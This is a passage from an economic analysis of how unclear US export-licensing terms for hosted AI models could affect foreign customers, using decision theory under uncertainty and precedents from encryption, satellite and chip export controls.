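A company can start using a hosted model in an afternoon, but some of what it then builds is hard to move to another model. A hospital that wants a model to sort X-ray reports may pay for months of testing on old cases and staff training. Economists call such spending irreversible, because much of it is wasted if the hospital loses the model. Another model would make different mistakes and need its own tests.

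Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave a rule for when to put it off. An investor should commit now only if

cost of delay > chance that the next period's news shows the commitment to be a mistake × size of the mistake.

Suppose the hospital would save €50,000 by starting now instead of next quarter, but losing the model once work had begun would cost it €1 million. It should wait if it sees more than a 5% chance of learning next quarter that it will lose access. The chance of good news doesn't affect this decision, because a hospital that waits can still go ahead when the good news comes. The rule also holds for investors who don't mind risk, or even enjoy it.

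A project can therefore look profitable on average and still be worth delaying. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) ran simulations and found that, under reasonable assumptions, an investor should wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the idea into a general account of how firms invest, in which the chance to wait for better information is itself valuable. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* argues that stable and credible government policy may encourage investment more than tax incentives do. If that holds for AI, a government that wants foreign hospitals to build on American models might achieve more by settling its licence terms than by subsidising exports.

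Uncertainty can also make a buyer delay without switching to another provider. Bernanke gives the example of a country that imports energy, just after the exporters have formed a cartel that may or may not last. Investors can build energy-intensive machines, which will pay best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving ones, which will pay best if it survives. Either kind would earn more than idle money, yet for a while investors may build neither, because they would lose more by choosing wrongly than by waiting. A hospital unsure about American licences might likewise put off buying either an American or a Chinese model.

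Waiting also makes sense only if the uncertainty is likely to shrink soon, as Bernanke points out. In late June 2026 a customer had a good reason to wait, because Anthropic was negotiating with the government. But a hospital waiting for the White House to publish its framework could wait for years. It would do better to treat the risk as a lasting drawback of using American models and choose now.

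Some customers would delay buying even if no licence were required. Bernanke mentions a firm deciding whether to buy today's computer or wait for a better and cheaper one, and AI customers face that decision every few months. A pause in large AI projects is therefore weak evidence of the effect of export controls.

### When nobody can name the odds

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a test with two urns. Each holds 100 balls, some red and some black. One has 50 of each, and you don't know the mix in the other. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but either way they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

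No estimate of the odds can justify preferring the known urn for both bets. Choosing it when betting on red suggests that the person thinks the other urn has fewer than 50 red balls, and choosing it when betting on black suggests that they think the other urn has fewer than 50 black balls. Both can't be true, because the other urn holds 100 balls in all. Many people kept to their choices even after Ellsberg explained the conflict. One of them was Leonard Savage, the statistician whose rules of rational choice they were breaking.

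Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for the quality of information that puts people off the second urn. Ambiguity is high when information is scarce or unreliable, or when sources disagree. Someone following the Anthropic dispute from abroad faced all three problems. Much of the news came from unnamed officials, and reporters who had seen the letter described its reasons differently.

He also proposed a rule for how cautious people choose. They work out what an option is worth on their best estimate of the odds, and again on the worst odds that still seem reasonable. They then take a weighted average:

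score = c × value on the best estimate + (1 − c) × value on the worst reasonable odds,

where c is their confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, set out a more cautious rule. Their decision-maker considers a whole set of plausible probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value within that set.

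Gilboa and Schmeidler assume that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options will like a mixture of them at least as much. With the unknown urn, for example, a person who could put half the stake on red and half on black would win $50 whatever the proportion of each colour, so the ambiguity would no longer matter. A company can do something similar by dividing its work between two providers, as long as the same event wouldn't stop both. That is hard to be sure of when both providers are American.

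Ambiguity can also keep customers with their current provider. Ellsberg noted that a familiar routine tends to feel less ambiguous than a new one, sometimes only because people overlook its dangers. A bank that has used an American model for two years knows its faults, and would have many questions about a new French or Chinese supplier. Unclear licence terms should therefore matter more to companies choosing their first provider than to those that already have one.

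People also accept ambiguity if the reward is large enough. Many of Ellsberg's subjects still preferred the known urn when it held only 49 winning balls, but he observed that they would switch if its odds got bad enough. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes the dislike of ambiguity as ubiquitous outside the laboratory. It is harder to say how strong that dislike is in a company with lawyers and a purchasing committee.

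### Keeping a second provider

Customers also worry about what a supplier will do once they depend on it. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider a new product that has only one seller and is expensive for customers to set up. Once customers have paid for the setup, the seller can raise the price. Customers who foresee this hold back, so the seller may earn more by committing in advance to let a competitor into the market. When setup costs are small, the seller can usually do just as well without this commitment.

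Losing a service is an extreme case of getting worse terms later, so customers who fear a cutoff have the same reason to want an alternative. A seller can make promises about its own prices, but it can't promise that its government won't restrict its sales, so the alternative must be outside that government's reach. A company that uses one American model through three clouds is protected if a data centre fails, but a licence requirement on the model would cut off access through all three.

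American developers might gain by making it easier for customers to switch providers. A hospital is more likely to sign a contract if it can download its data and test cases in a form that another provider's model can use. The developer would find it harder to keep existing customers, but it might win others that would not otherwise have signed.

### When providers withdraw more than they must

A customer can also lose access because its provider fears breaking the law. In an invented example, a provider earns $20,000 a year from a small software firm in Nairobi and estimates that an illegal export would cost it $5 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. It would be better off dropping the firm if it saw more than a 0.4% chance that serving it was illegal. For a bank that brings in $2 million a year, the chance would have to exceed 40%. The provider could pay a lawyer $30,000 to find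 out whether the rule applies, which would be worthwhile for the bank but would cost more than the Nairobi firm brings in each year.

Unclear rules thus lead providers to over-comply, and small customers suffer most. The firm in Nairobi can't rely on its own reading of the rule, because its provider may be less sure that the firm is allowed to use the model. Clearer wording would help such customers, though it would not have helped Anthropic in June.

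### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company can choose between provider A, an American developer whose model is worth 10 a year to it, and provider B, whose model is worth 8 and carries no licence risk. If officials cut off A, the company loses 20 in stalled work and rushed repairs. If p is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, relying on A alone is worth 10 − 20p a year on average, which is more than B's 8 as long as p is below 10%.

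The company can also use A and keep B on standby. It pays 0.8 a year for a small contract and regular tests, and a cutoff then costs it only 4, so the arrangement is worth 9.2 − 4p. This is more than A alone is worth when p is above 5%, and more than B alone is worth when p is below 30%.

| Yearly chance of a cutoff | A alone | A with B on standby | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.16 | 8 |
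| 5% | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 10% | 8 | 8.8 | 8 |
| 20% | 6 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 30% | 4 | 8 | 8 |

If A's licence has clear terms and the company can see that p is 1%, it should use A without a standby. Now suppose the terms are secret and p could be anything from 1% to 20%. A buyer that follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule looks at the 20% row, where the standby arrangement is worth most, so it stays with A and pays for B as insurance.

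Ellsberg's rule separates the effect of ambiguity from the effect of the risk itself. Suppose the company's best guess is that p is 3%. If it trusted that guess, it would use A alone. If it gives a weight of more than about 12% to the worst case of 20%, it should pay for the standby. Its estimate hasn't changed, so the extra spending is due entirely to the unclear terms. But however cautious the company is, it won't leave A, because even the worst case is well below the 30% at which B alone becomes the better choice.

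The result depends heavily on what the standby costs. At 0.2 a year, it is the best choice whenever p is between 1.25% and 45%. That range shrinks as the cost rises, and disappears at 1.6. A company that plans for the 20% case will keep a standby if it costs less than 1.2, and leave A if it costs more. Cheap standbys help American providers keep nervous customers. A translation agency can probably arrange one for little more than the price of some tests. A hospital would have to repeat months of checks on a second model, so it is more likely to choose between A and B without a standby.

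The example leaves out B's own risks. If B were a Chinese provider with a 5% chance of a cutoff that did the same damage, B would be worth 7 instead of 8, and the company would be slower to leave A.

### A tariff threat that ended

The best evidence that such fears affect trade comes from US tariffs on Chinese goods. From 1980 the United States charged the same low tariffs on Chinese goods as on those from most other countries, but Congress could take this status away. In the 1990s Congress voted every year on whether to do so, and the House of Representatives voted in favour three times. Losing the status in 2000 would have raised the average tariff from 4% to 31%. Business leaders who wanted the status made permanent complained even about proposals to renew it with conditions, and the head of a toy company told the Senate that "Conditionality means uncertainty".

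China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and its status became permanent. The tariffs its exporters paid hardly changed, so any effect should have come from the end of the threat of higher tariffs. *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017) compared about 3,000 categories of goods. Some would have faced a huge tariff rise if China had lost its status, and others almost none. Between 2000 and 2005, exports to the United States grew faster in the categories where the threat had been larger.

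Other things could have caused this pattern, such as a growing American taste for those goods or better Chinese factories. Handley and Limão therefore looked at American imports of the same goods from Taiwan and at Chinese exports of them to Europe, and found no similar effect in either. The effect appeared only in industries where a firm has to spend a lot to start exporting, as theories of irreversible investment predict.

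They estimate that ending the threat raised China's exports to the United States by about 38%, roughly a third of the growth in those years. Exporters had behaved as if they had a 13% chance of losing the status each year, though Congress never took it away. Much of the effect came from narrowing the range of possible tariffs, and the rest from a lower expected tariff.

Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Policy Dynamics*, dispute this timing. They studied trade between the US and China from 1950 to 2008 and estimated that the chance of China losing its trade status fell sharply between 1986 and 1992, then changed little. They attribute much of the boom after 2001 to a slow response to the lower tariffs of 1980. Handley and Limão's result for industries where starting to export is expensive doesn't rule this out, since firms in those industries might also take longest to respond.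 If Alessandria and colleagues are right, a decade in which China kept its status did more than the formal guarantee. Foreign AI customers might then learn more from several years of smooth releases than from a promise in a regulation.

The tariff case resembles a revocable licence more than an unclear one, because exporters knew how high the tariff would be and when Congress would vote. They were also sellers deciding whether to enter a market, while an AI customer is a buyer that can add a second supplier fairly easily. The study therefore supports the claim that a threat can hold back trade before anyone carries it out, but it provides little evidence about the extra effect of secrecy.

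Buyers of goods can also stock up before a possible tariff. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2019) explains that this can keep trade high for a while and then make it fall sharply, even if the tariff never comes. AI customers can't store next year's answers from a hosted model, but they can download an open-weight model and keep it in reserve, so a scare about licences might affect downloads before sales.

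### Why a government might limit its own power

Governments may want the power that worries these customers. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman point out in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that many global networks run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Their main examples include SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. A hosted frontier model is a similar hub because customers worldwide send requests to a handful of companies, most of them subject to American law.

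Using this power gives others a reason to escape it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), model a powerful state that threatens to cut off trade or finance unless others do as it asks. The threat works because the alternatives are poor, so other governments spend money on improving them. Each country may be right to protect itself, but when many do so separately, they break up a system that had benefited them all. The powerful state also loses influence, so it may do better by committing in advance to use its power less.

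A standby provider can greatly reduce the American government's influence over a buyer. In the worked example, a cutoff costs the company 20 if it relies on A alone, but only 4 if it has a standby. Spending 0.8 a year on the standby therefore removes four-fifths of the harm the government could threaten, even though A keeps its customer and may not notice any change. If officials could convincingly limit the risk of a cutoff to 1%, the company would drop the standby and a cutoff would again cost it 20, so the government would have a stronger threat, though one it had promised to use less often.

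Officials may have good reasons to refuse this bargain. If they restrict a model because it can break into hospitals' computers, they may not care much about influence over its customers. They may also worry that a binding promise would stop them from acting on an unforeseen danger. The argument for self-restraint is much stronger when the buyers are ordinary customers in allied countries than when the model has just failed a security test.

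### Refusals and quality gaps

A clear refusal is more certain to lose customers than an unclear licence. If officials refuse a licence for A, the company in the example has to use B, whatever its attitude to risk. Under the unclear licence, even the most cautious version of the company kept A as its main provider. Publishing the terms could therefore lose customers if they show that officials will refuse most applications.

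A large difference in quality can matter more than either problem. If B were worth only 5, the company would prefer A alone until the chance of a cutoff reached 25%, so it would stay with A even if it planned for the 20% case and had no standby. Even after a refusal, the company might move to an older model from the same provider instead of to B. Anthropic left its older models running when it withdrew Fable 5, and a company that valued one of them at 8.5 would have preferred it to a rival's model worth 8.

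Unclear terms matter far more when the gap between A and B is small. If B were worth 9.5, the company would leave A once p passed 2.5%, and a standby would never be worth paying for. Unclear terms should therefore do the most harm where foreign models are nearly as good as American ones. Foreign models are more likely to be that close in routine translation than in the hardest programming, though any new release could change this.

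### What the evidence would have to show

The theories lead to different expectations about what customers, providers and governments will do.

| Mechanism | What should happen if it matters | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying costly commitments | Customers postpone projects that are hard to move, with American and rival providers alike, while they expect news soon | They quickly commit such projects to a rival |
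| Dislike of ambiguity | Customers buy less protection once officials publish the terms, even if the risk of a cutoff stays the same | Only actual cutoffs change what they do |
| A second provider | Customers keep the American model and add one outside American control, especially where a standby is cheap | They leave altogether, or add only American providers |
| Over-compliance | Providers drop small or hard-to-check customers whom no rule clearly covers | They cut off only the customers whom a rule names |
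| Reducing dependence on a powerful state | Foreign governments pay for alternatives that companies would not buy for themselves | They leave the choice to companies |

Companies also use several AI providers to get lower prices or to guard against ordinary breakdowns, so counting those with a second provider would exaggerate the effect of licences. A better test would compare a developer's foreign customers with its American ones, much as Handley and Limão used Taiwan and Europe for comparison. Both groups face the same prices, breakdowns and rival models, but foreign customers face more of the licence risk. The comparison is imperfect because American customers also lost Fable 5 and may have become more careful too. Sales figures would be a poor measure, since a company that pays for a standby may still send all its daily work to its American provider.

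## What did earlier export licensing do to sales abroad?

The United States required export licences for encryption software, satellites and advanced chips before it restricted AI models. Each time, American companies said they were losing foreign customers. Encryption is the closest precedent because it was software that ordinary foreign businesses wanted, and officials often would not explain why they had refused a licence.

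### The 40-bit limit

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible string, so shorter keys are weaker. In the early 1990s the United States classified this software as a munition, so companies needed the State Department's permission to export it. From 1992 the department generally moved mass-market programs with weak 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. After a single review, a company could sell these programs in most countries without asking permission again.

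A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, which was too few to be secure by the mid-1990s. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days with a single $83,000 computer, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried them all in about 15 days. The previous summer, a French researcher had used about 120 networked workstations to break a 40-bit key and read the name and address on a test order sent to the browser company Netscape.

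Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every possible value. A 128-bit key, which Netscape could sell to Americans, has 2^88 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, and the student's computer would have taken about 10^25 years to try them all. A billion computers, each a billion times faster, would still have taken about 13 million years. The American government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) used 56-bit keys, which took 65,536 times as much work to search as 40-bit keys. The student's computer would have taken about 2,750 years to do that, though 10,000 such computers could have done it in 100 days.

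The National Research Council's committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The limit also weakened security inside the United States. Netscape put 40-bit encryption in its downloadable browser, because foreigners could download it too, and kept the stronger version for boxed copies. Far more Americans used the download. Other companies sold a single weak version everywhere, because marketing and supporting two versions cost much more than writing them.

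### Licences case by case

A company that wanted to export stronger encryption usually had to apply to the State Department, and the NSA examined the product. The department could take as long as it liked and could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest. It did not have to give its reasons, which were sometimes classified, and no independent body heard appeals.

Officials usually let banks and American-controlled companies abroad have stronger encryption, but this practice was not in the regulations, and sellers often couldn't find out in advance whether a customer counted as American-controlled. One American company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its contacts in government expected a "rubber-stamp" approval, but more than a year later the company was still waiting.

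It was also unclear what counted as an export, such as whether an American who put encryption software on the internet had exported it if a German downloaded it. In 1994 a State Department official told a lawyer that posting was acceptable if only people in the United States and Canada could connect. It was also acceptable if the file's name changed every few minutes and a public notice gave the current name and said the software was for American and Canadian use only. This advice did not bind the department, even towards the person who had asked for it.

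Officials told the National Research Council's committee that they approved nearly every application within weeks. Companies replied that they didn't apply when officials had already warned them that a product would not be approved, and that officials counted the processing time only from the end of long negotiations over a product's design. Both accounts can be true, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how much the rules restricted exports. Public complaints are also an imperfect measure, because some companies would criticise the system only in confidence, for fear that officials would hold it against their next application.

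Some foreign customers knew that a licence would take a long time, so they never approached American sellers. The committee did not estimate how many, and the sellers could hardly have known.

### Key recovery and the opening of 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved responsibility for commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department (Wolfe 1998, *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*). Companies could then export products with keys of up to 56 bits, but only if they submitted a plan for building and selling products with key recovery, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Key recovery lets someone other than the user retrieve the key. Reinsch (1996), the Commerce official responsible for export controls, had told the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* that a company would usually leave its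 keys with a trusted private firm, which would release them only to the owner or to police with court authorization.

The key-recovery condition was easier to understand than an unexplained refusal, but it gave foreign buyers a new reason to stay away. A German bank, for example, was unlikely to want a product designed to let American police obtain its keys. An official advisory committee found in 1998 that foreign governments and local security companies were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. This claim was exaggerated, but the key-recovery policy made it easy to believe.

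Officials relaxed the rules again in 1998. In January 2000 they largely stopped limiting key length and let companies export "retail" encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a one-time review, without key recovery. The new rules were hard to read. Lawyers complained in FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* about the long and convoluted definitions of terms such as "retail encryption software" and "publicly available". Sellers, not their foreign customers, had to work through these definitions.

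### What foreign buyers did

The Clinton administration ordered a market study in late 1994, after software companies complained that export controls were hurting their sales without helping national security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Assessment of the Current and Future International Market for Software Products*. The Commerce Department and the NSA published a censored version in January 1996. Banisar (1996) reproduced its summary in a notice from the privacy group EPIC.

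The Commerce Department asked staff at 31 American embassies about the local encryption market. Sources in 14 countries said that export controls limited the American market share, while sources in seven saw little or no effect. In most countries, American sales were keeping up with demand. The exceptions were Switzerland, Denmark and the United Kingdom, where local sources reported a falling American share and blamed the controls. These findings were mostly informed opinion, because few countries had usable statistics on encryption sales.

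Commerce also sent a questionnaire to 206 software companies and other interested parties, and 36 encryption producers completed it. Only seven of the companies that answered used State's licensing system, and State had refused licences to two. Just one could give specific examples of a foreign competitor winning a sale because of a refusal. Many others had avoided applying. Large companies added weak encryption that they knew would qualify for export, while many small security companies sold only to Americans and turned away interested foreign buyers.

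Reinsch called the response disappointing and concluded that many companies could not or would not put a figure on their losses. There are innocent reasons for this. The National Research Council pointed out that a foreign buyer may never invite an American company to bid, and that a buyer who rejects a bid need not say why. Even when a company clearly lost a sale because of encryption, it is hard to say how much of the price to count as a loss. A customer who turns down an office system because of its weak encryption has refused the whole system, although the encryption may have been a very small part of it.

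The forecasts of lost sales differed enormously, partly because they counted different things. Trade groups representing companies that wanted looser controls produced or publicised every forecast in the table.

| Figure | Who put it forward | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million in 1993 | Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by a computer-security association | Known losses |
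| $6 billion to $9 billion in 1993 | Business Software Alliance | Revenue "at risk" |
| $3 billion to $6 billion in 2000 | Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies | Possible losses on encryption products |
| $30 billion to $60 billion in 2000 | The same group | Possible losses on the computer systems sold with them |

People repeated the largest estimate with more certainty than the original had. A news story that Bridges (1996) reposted said American companies "will lose" as much as 30% of an expected $200 billion in computer sales, or $60 billion. The group behind the figure had estimated how much revenue was at risk, not how much would be lost. The National Research Council's committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It accepted only that the lowest estimates, a few hundred million dollars a year, were already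 significant and would probably grow.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. A lobbying group called Americans for Computer Privacy paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for an American security company. Those ties don't make the count wrong, but the survey didn't measure how many of the products were sold. An earlier version covered more than 800 foreign and American products, and the researchers had obtained working copies of fewer than 10% of them.

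The same researchers found that foreign companies used the American rules in their advertising. A British firm called American export versions "crippled". An Estonian firm promised long keys and no back doors, and a Finnish one gave freedom from American restrictions as one of six reasons to buy its product.

Among foreign suppliers, the German company Brokat had the clearest success. Banks wanted customers to use their accounts through Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, but the export versions had only 40-bit encryption. Brokat sold banks software that added 128-bit encryption to those browsers during a session. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European internet-banking market, according to the advisory committee that reported on key recovery. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, because Brokat had used the gap in American products to sell banks other software.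 American companies therefore lost sales of other software as well as encryption. The banks' customers still used American browsers, however, so Brokat became an additional supplier and did not replace the American ones.

In the mid-1990s, two programmers in Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, also wrote SSLeay, a free version of the software that protects web connections, with full-strength encryption. Anyone running a website outside the United States could use it without an American licence. After Young and Hudson went to work for the American security company RSA, other programmers continued the project as OpenSSL from the end of 1998. OpenSSL became a standard part of web servers worldwide, including in the United States. Sales figures would not have shown this shift, because the code was free.

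The Lotus Notes affair in Sweden was more about trust than the strength of the encryption. Lotus, an American company that IBM had bought, gave the international edition of its office software 64-bit keys. To get permission to export it, Lotus encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them. The NSA had to search only 2^40 keys, while anyone else had to search 2^64, about 17 million times as many. Lotus announced this in January 1996, but in November 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials had been using the software without realising that the NSA held part of the key. It is unclear whether many Swedish offices then gave up Notes, which would have meant moving their shared documents to another system and changing how they worked.

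### Why American software companies kept their lead

American companies lost some business because of the controls, mostly in specialised security software. One company told the National Research Council's committee, through its trade association, that it had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES encryption products to a foreign firm. But encryption software made up only 1% to 3% of the software market at the time of the Commerce study. American companies made about 75% of the general-purpose software products on sale abroad, such as word processors and databases, and all the general-purpose products with encryption that Commerce found were American.

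Most customers did not choose these products for their encryption. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, wrote in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* that users wanted encryption built into the applications and networks they already had, and would not pay more for it than the threat seemed to justify. A Danish company could add a local security program to its American word processor without switching to a Danish word processor, and it probably could not have found a Danish one as good. Switching became even harder once the company had thousands of documents in the American format.

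The controls also ended before foreign companies could build on their advantage. After January 2000, American companies could put strong encryption into the browsers and operating systems that foreigners already used. Brokat became insolvent in 2001, but the internet crash and its own expensive acquisitions contributed heavily, so its failure can't be attributed to the new export rules alone. Some foreign security companies lasted. The Israeli firm Check Point was already the leading seller of firewalls, but 45% of its revenue came from the United States, where American competitors could sell encryption of any strength, so it was evidently winning customers for other reasons too.

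The industry's largest forecasts were for 2000, and they were never fairly tested because the government removed most of the restrictions that January, perhaps partly in response to them. If the rules had stayed the same, growing use of the internet would probably have made weak encryption a much bigger handicap.

Refusal probably did most of the harm, because foreigners could not buy the strong version of most American products. The 40-bit limit was clear, and buyers disliked it because 40-bit encryption was weak. Delay and unclear terms added to the harm. Reinsch reported that foreign buyers widely believed strong American products could not be exported at all, and said this belief reduced demand. In fact, banks and some other customers could get them. A foreign bank that didn't know this might have bought from Brokat without asking whether it qualified for a licence. Reinsch's account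 is the best evidence in the encryption case that unclear terms drove customers away, though nobody counted how often this happened.

### Satellites

Commercial satellites moved in the opposite direction in 1999, from Commerce's list to State's munitions list, after a congressional investigation into whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets. State's rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covered parts as well as complete satellites. A European manufacturer that used one controlled American component could need American permission to sell the finished satellite or have it launched abroad.

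European companies responded by designing satellites without American parts. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold communications satellites that it described as "ITAR-free", and Chinese rockets launched several of them. A customer who wanted a cheap Chinese launch had little choice but to buy such a satellite, because the United States effectively refused to allow Chinese launches of satellites with controlled parts.

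For most others, the problem was delay. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) drew on a compulsory Commerce Department survey of 274 space companies and business units, of which 202 responded. The State Department refused fewer than 1% of their licence applications from 2003 to 2006. Yet the companies reported that ITAR had lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales, mainly because applications took so long. American engineers often needed an approved agreement before they could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one had grown to more than three months. Complying with export controls cost the industry another $49 million a year, and the burden was heavier for small suppliers.

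The American share of the world's satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), which looked back at the 2007 study. The fall began when the rules changed, but the late 1990s were also an exceptional time for American manufacturers, who were building dozens of satellites for two telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. Those orders would have ended anyway. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the American share of all commercial communications satellites had fallen by 20% since 1999, but by only 10% for satellites in geostationary orbit, which Iridium and Globalstar did not use. The 10% figure is probably a fairer guide to the effect of the controls, though it also reflects other causes.

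European governments had wanted their own space industry long before 1999. Some American companies claimed that the European Space Agency was telling European firms to find suppliers outside the United States and was funding the development of competing products. ITAR gave the agency a good argument for doing this, but the agency might have supported European suppliers anyway. The companies in the survey ranked export controls as the biggest barrier to foreign sales, followed by customers' preference for home suppliers.

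Later studies added less new evidence than their number suggests. In February 2008 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that the controls had weakened the industry and hit smaller suppliers especially hard, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (2008). But according to *Report released on harmful ITAR effects to US space industry*, its study relied on a government survey of more than 200 companies. This was apparently the survey the Air Force had used.

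The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), which represents manufacturers, later estimated that American companies lost $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the $588 million a year that companies had reported to Commerce for 2003 to 2006. SpaceNews reports that more than 70% of the satellite and component makers that answered an AIA survey said they had lost sales, though that percentage doesn't show how much each company lost.

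Unclear terms played a part, though they seem to have mattered less than delay. Many of the 3,780 organisations that answered the Bureau of Industry and Security's later survey did not understand the rules on space products. The bureau had a stake in the result, since the government was about to move many of these products from the State Department's control to the bureau's. Still, Thales also found the rules hard to follow. Customers had bought its ITAR-free line to avoid needing American permission, but in 2013 it emerged that an American supplier had been selling Thales parts that ITAR did cover, and Thales stopped offering the line.

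Export licensing hurt satellite sales for longer than it hurt encryption sales. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's list in 2014, but by then foreign manufacturers had spent 15 years finding or developing other suppliers and had little reason to drop them. Satellite buyers also can't switch back as quickly as software users, because they may order a new satellite only once in many years. Market share since then is a poor measure of how much business came back, because SpaceX has built thousands of satellites for its own network and changed the industry.

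### Chips and other advanced technology

Most of the figures for encryption and satellites come from companies describing their own losses. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, instead used share prices, company accounts and supply-chain records to examine what happened when BIS put Chinese organisations on its restricted lists. The best known of these is the Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to supply organisations on it, and BIS presumes it will refuse. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019, and Huawei also lost access to Google's software.

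The study covers other industries as well as chips. Most of the affected American suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and the Chinese targets included telecommunications and transport companies. The researchers compared American suppliers that had a newly listed customer with other exporters to China that had none, matching companies by industry and size. They followed both groups from three years before the listing to three years after. The comparison helps separate the effect of the controls from that of the 2018–2019 trade war, because tariffs affected both groups.

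In the 20 trading days after a listing, an affected supplier's shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than would be expected from the market's movements. This reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, and the combined value of all 156 suppliers in that part of the study by about $130 billion. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so the $130 billion is not a year's lost sales. The suppliers' accounts give more direct evidence of the effect on their business. Compared with similar companies, their revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, while investment did not change significantly.

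The suppliers did not find enough new customers to make up for this, so their total number of customers fell. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers had gained customers at home or in allied countries within three years. That is unsurprising for a supplier that designed its part for a Chinese phone maker, since few other companies may want it.

The Chinese companies coped better. They lost American suppliers but formed new relationships with Chinese ones, so their number of suppliers hardly changed. They also seem to have bought more from their existing suppliers in other countries, as those suppliers' revenue rose after the listings, especially for suppliers based in countries allied with the United States. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold more chip-making machines to Chinese customers until the Dutch government restricted those sales too. American officials could block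 American suppliers at once but had to persuade other governments to block the rest.

Licence refusals caused most of the harm to listed companies, whose suppliers knew they were listed and that BIS would probably turn down an application. But American suppliers' relationships with unlisted Chinese companies also suffered. After a listing, affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers than similar companies did, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. These percentages are large partly because the underlying numbers are small. Over the whole period, an affected supplier ended an average of about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years.

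Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers were being cautious. An unlisted customer might pass the goods to a listed one, which could put the supplier in breach of the rules, or BIS might list the customer next. If so, this is over-compliance on a large scale, caused by uncertainty about who the customer really is and what officials will do. But the data don't show who ended each relationship. A Chinese company that watched a competitor lose its American suppliers overnight had good reason to look for other suppliers before it was listed too. The records are also incomplete, because they come partly from company filings and press releases, and a supplier may have stopped mentioning its Chinese customers while still selling to them.

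The effects lasted at least the three years the researchers followed. The study does not show whether the Chinese customers would return if BIS removed them from its lists. By then, an American supplier would often have to win the business back from a Chinese competitor that had spent those years learning to make the same product.

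## What happened when cloud and software services were cut off?

When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, the company lost American software as well as American parts. Software is the closer comparison for a hosted AI model, because a supplier can often stop it remotely. The Huawei listing was an export control, but most of the later cutoffs came from sanctions, which forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries, whatever the product. The effect on a customer who loses access is much the same under either.

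### Huawei loses Google's apps

Google publishes the core of Android as open-source code, so Huawei could keep using it. But phone makers need Google's permission to install the Play Store, Maps and YouTube, and after the listing Google needed an export licence to supply these apps for new Huawei models. Huawei launched the Mate 30 without them in September 2019.

Owners of older Huawei phones were less affected. On 20 May BIS issued a temporary general licence that let American companies continue four categories of transaction with Huawei, according to White & Case's *US Designates Huawei to Entity List, Issues Temporary General License*. The licence let Huawei support existing handsets and send them software updates, as LexBlog (2019) explained. Other transactions still faced the Entity List's usual presumption of denial, according to the Federal Register's *Temporary General License* (2020).

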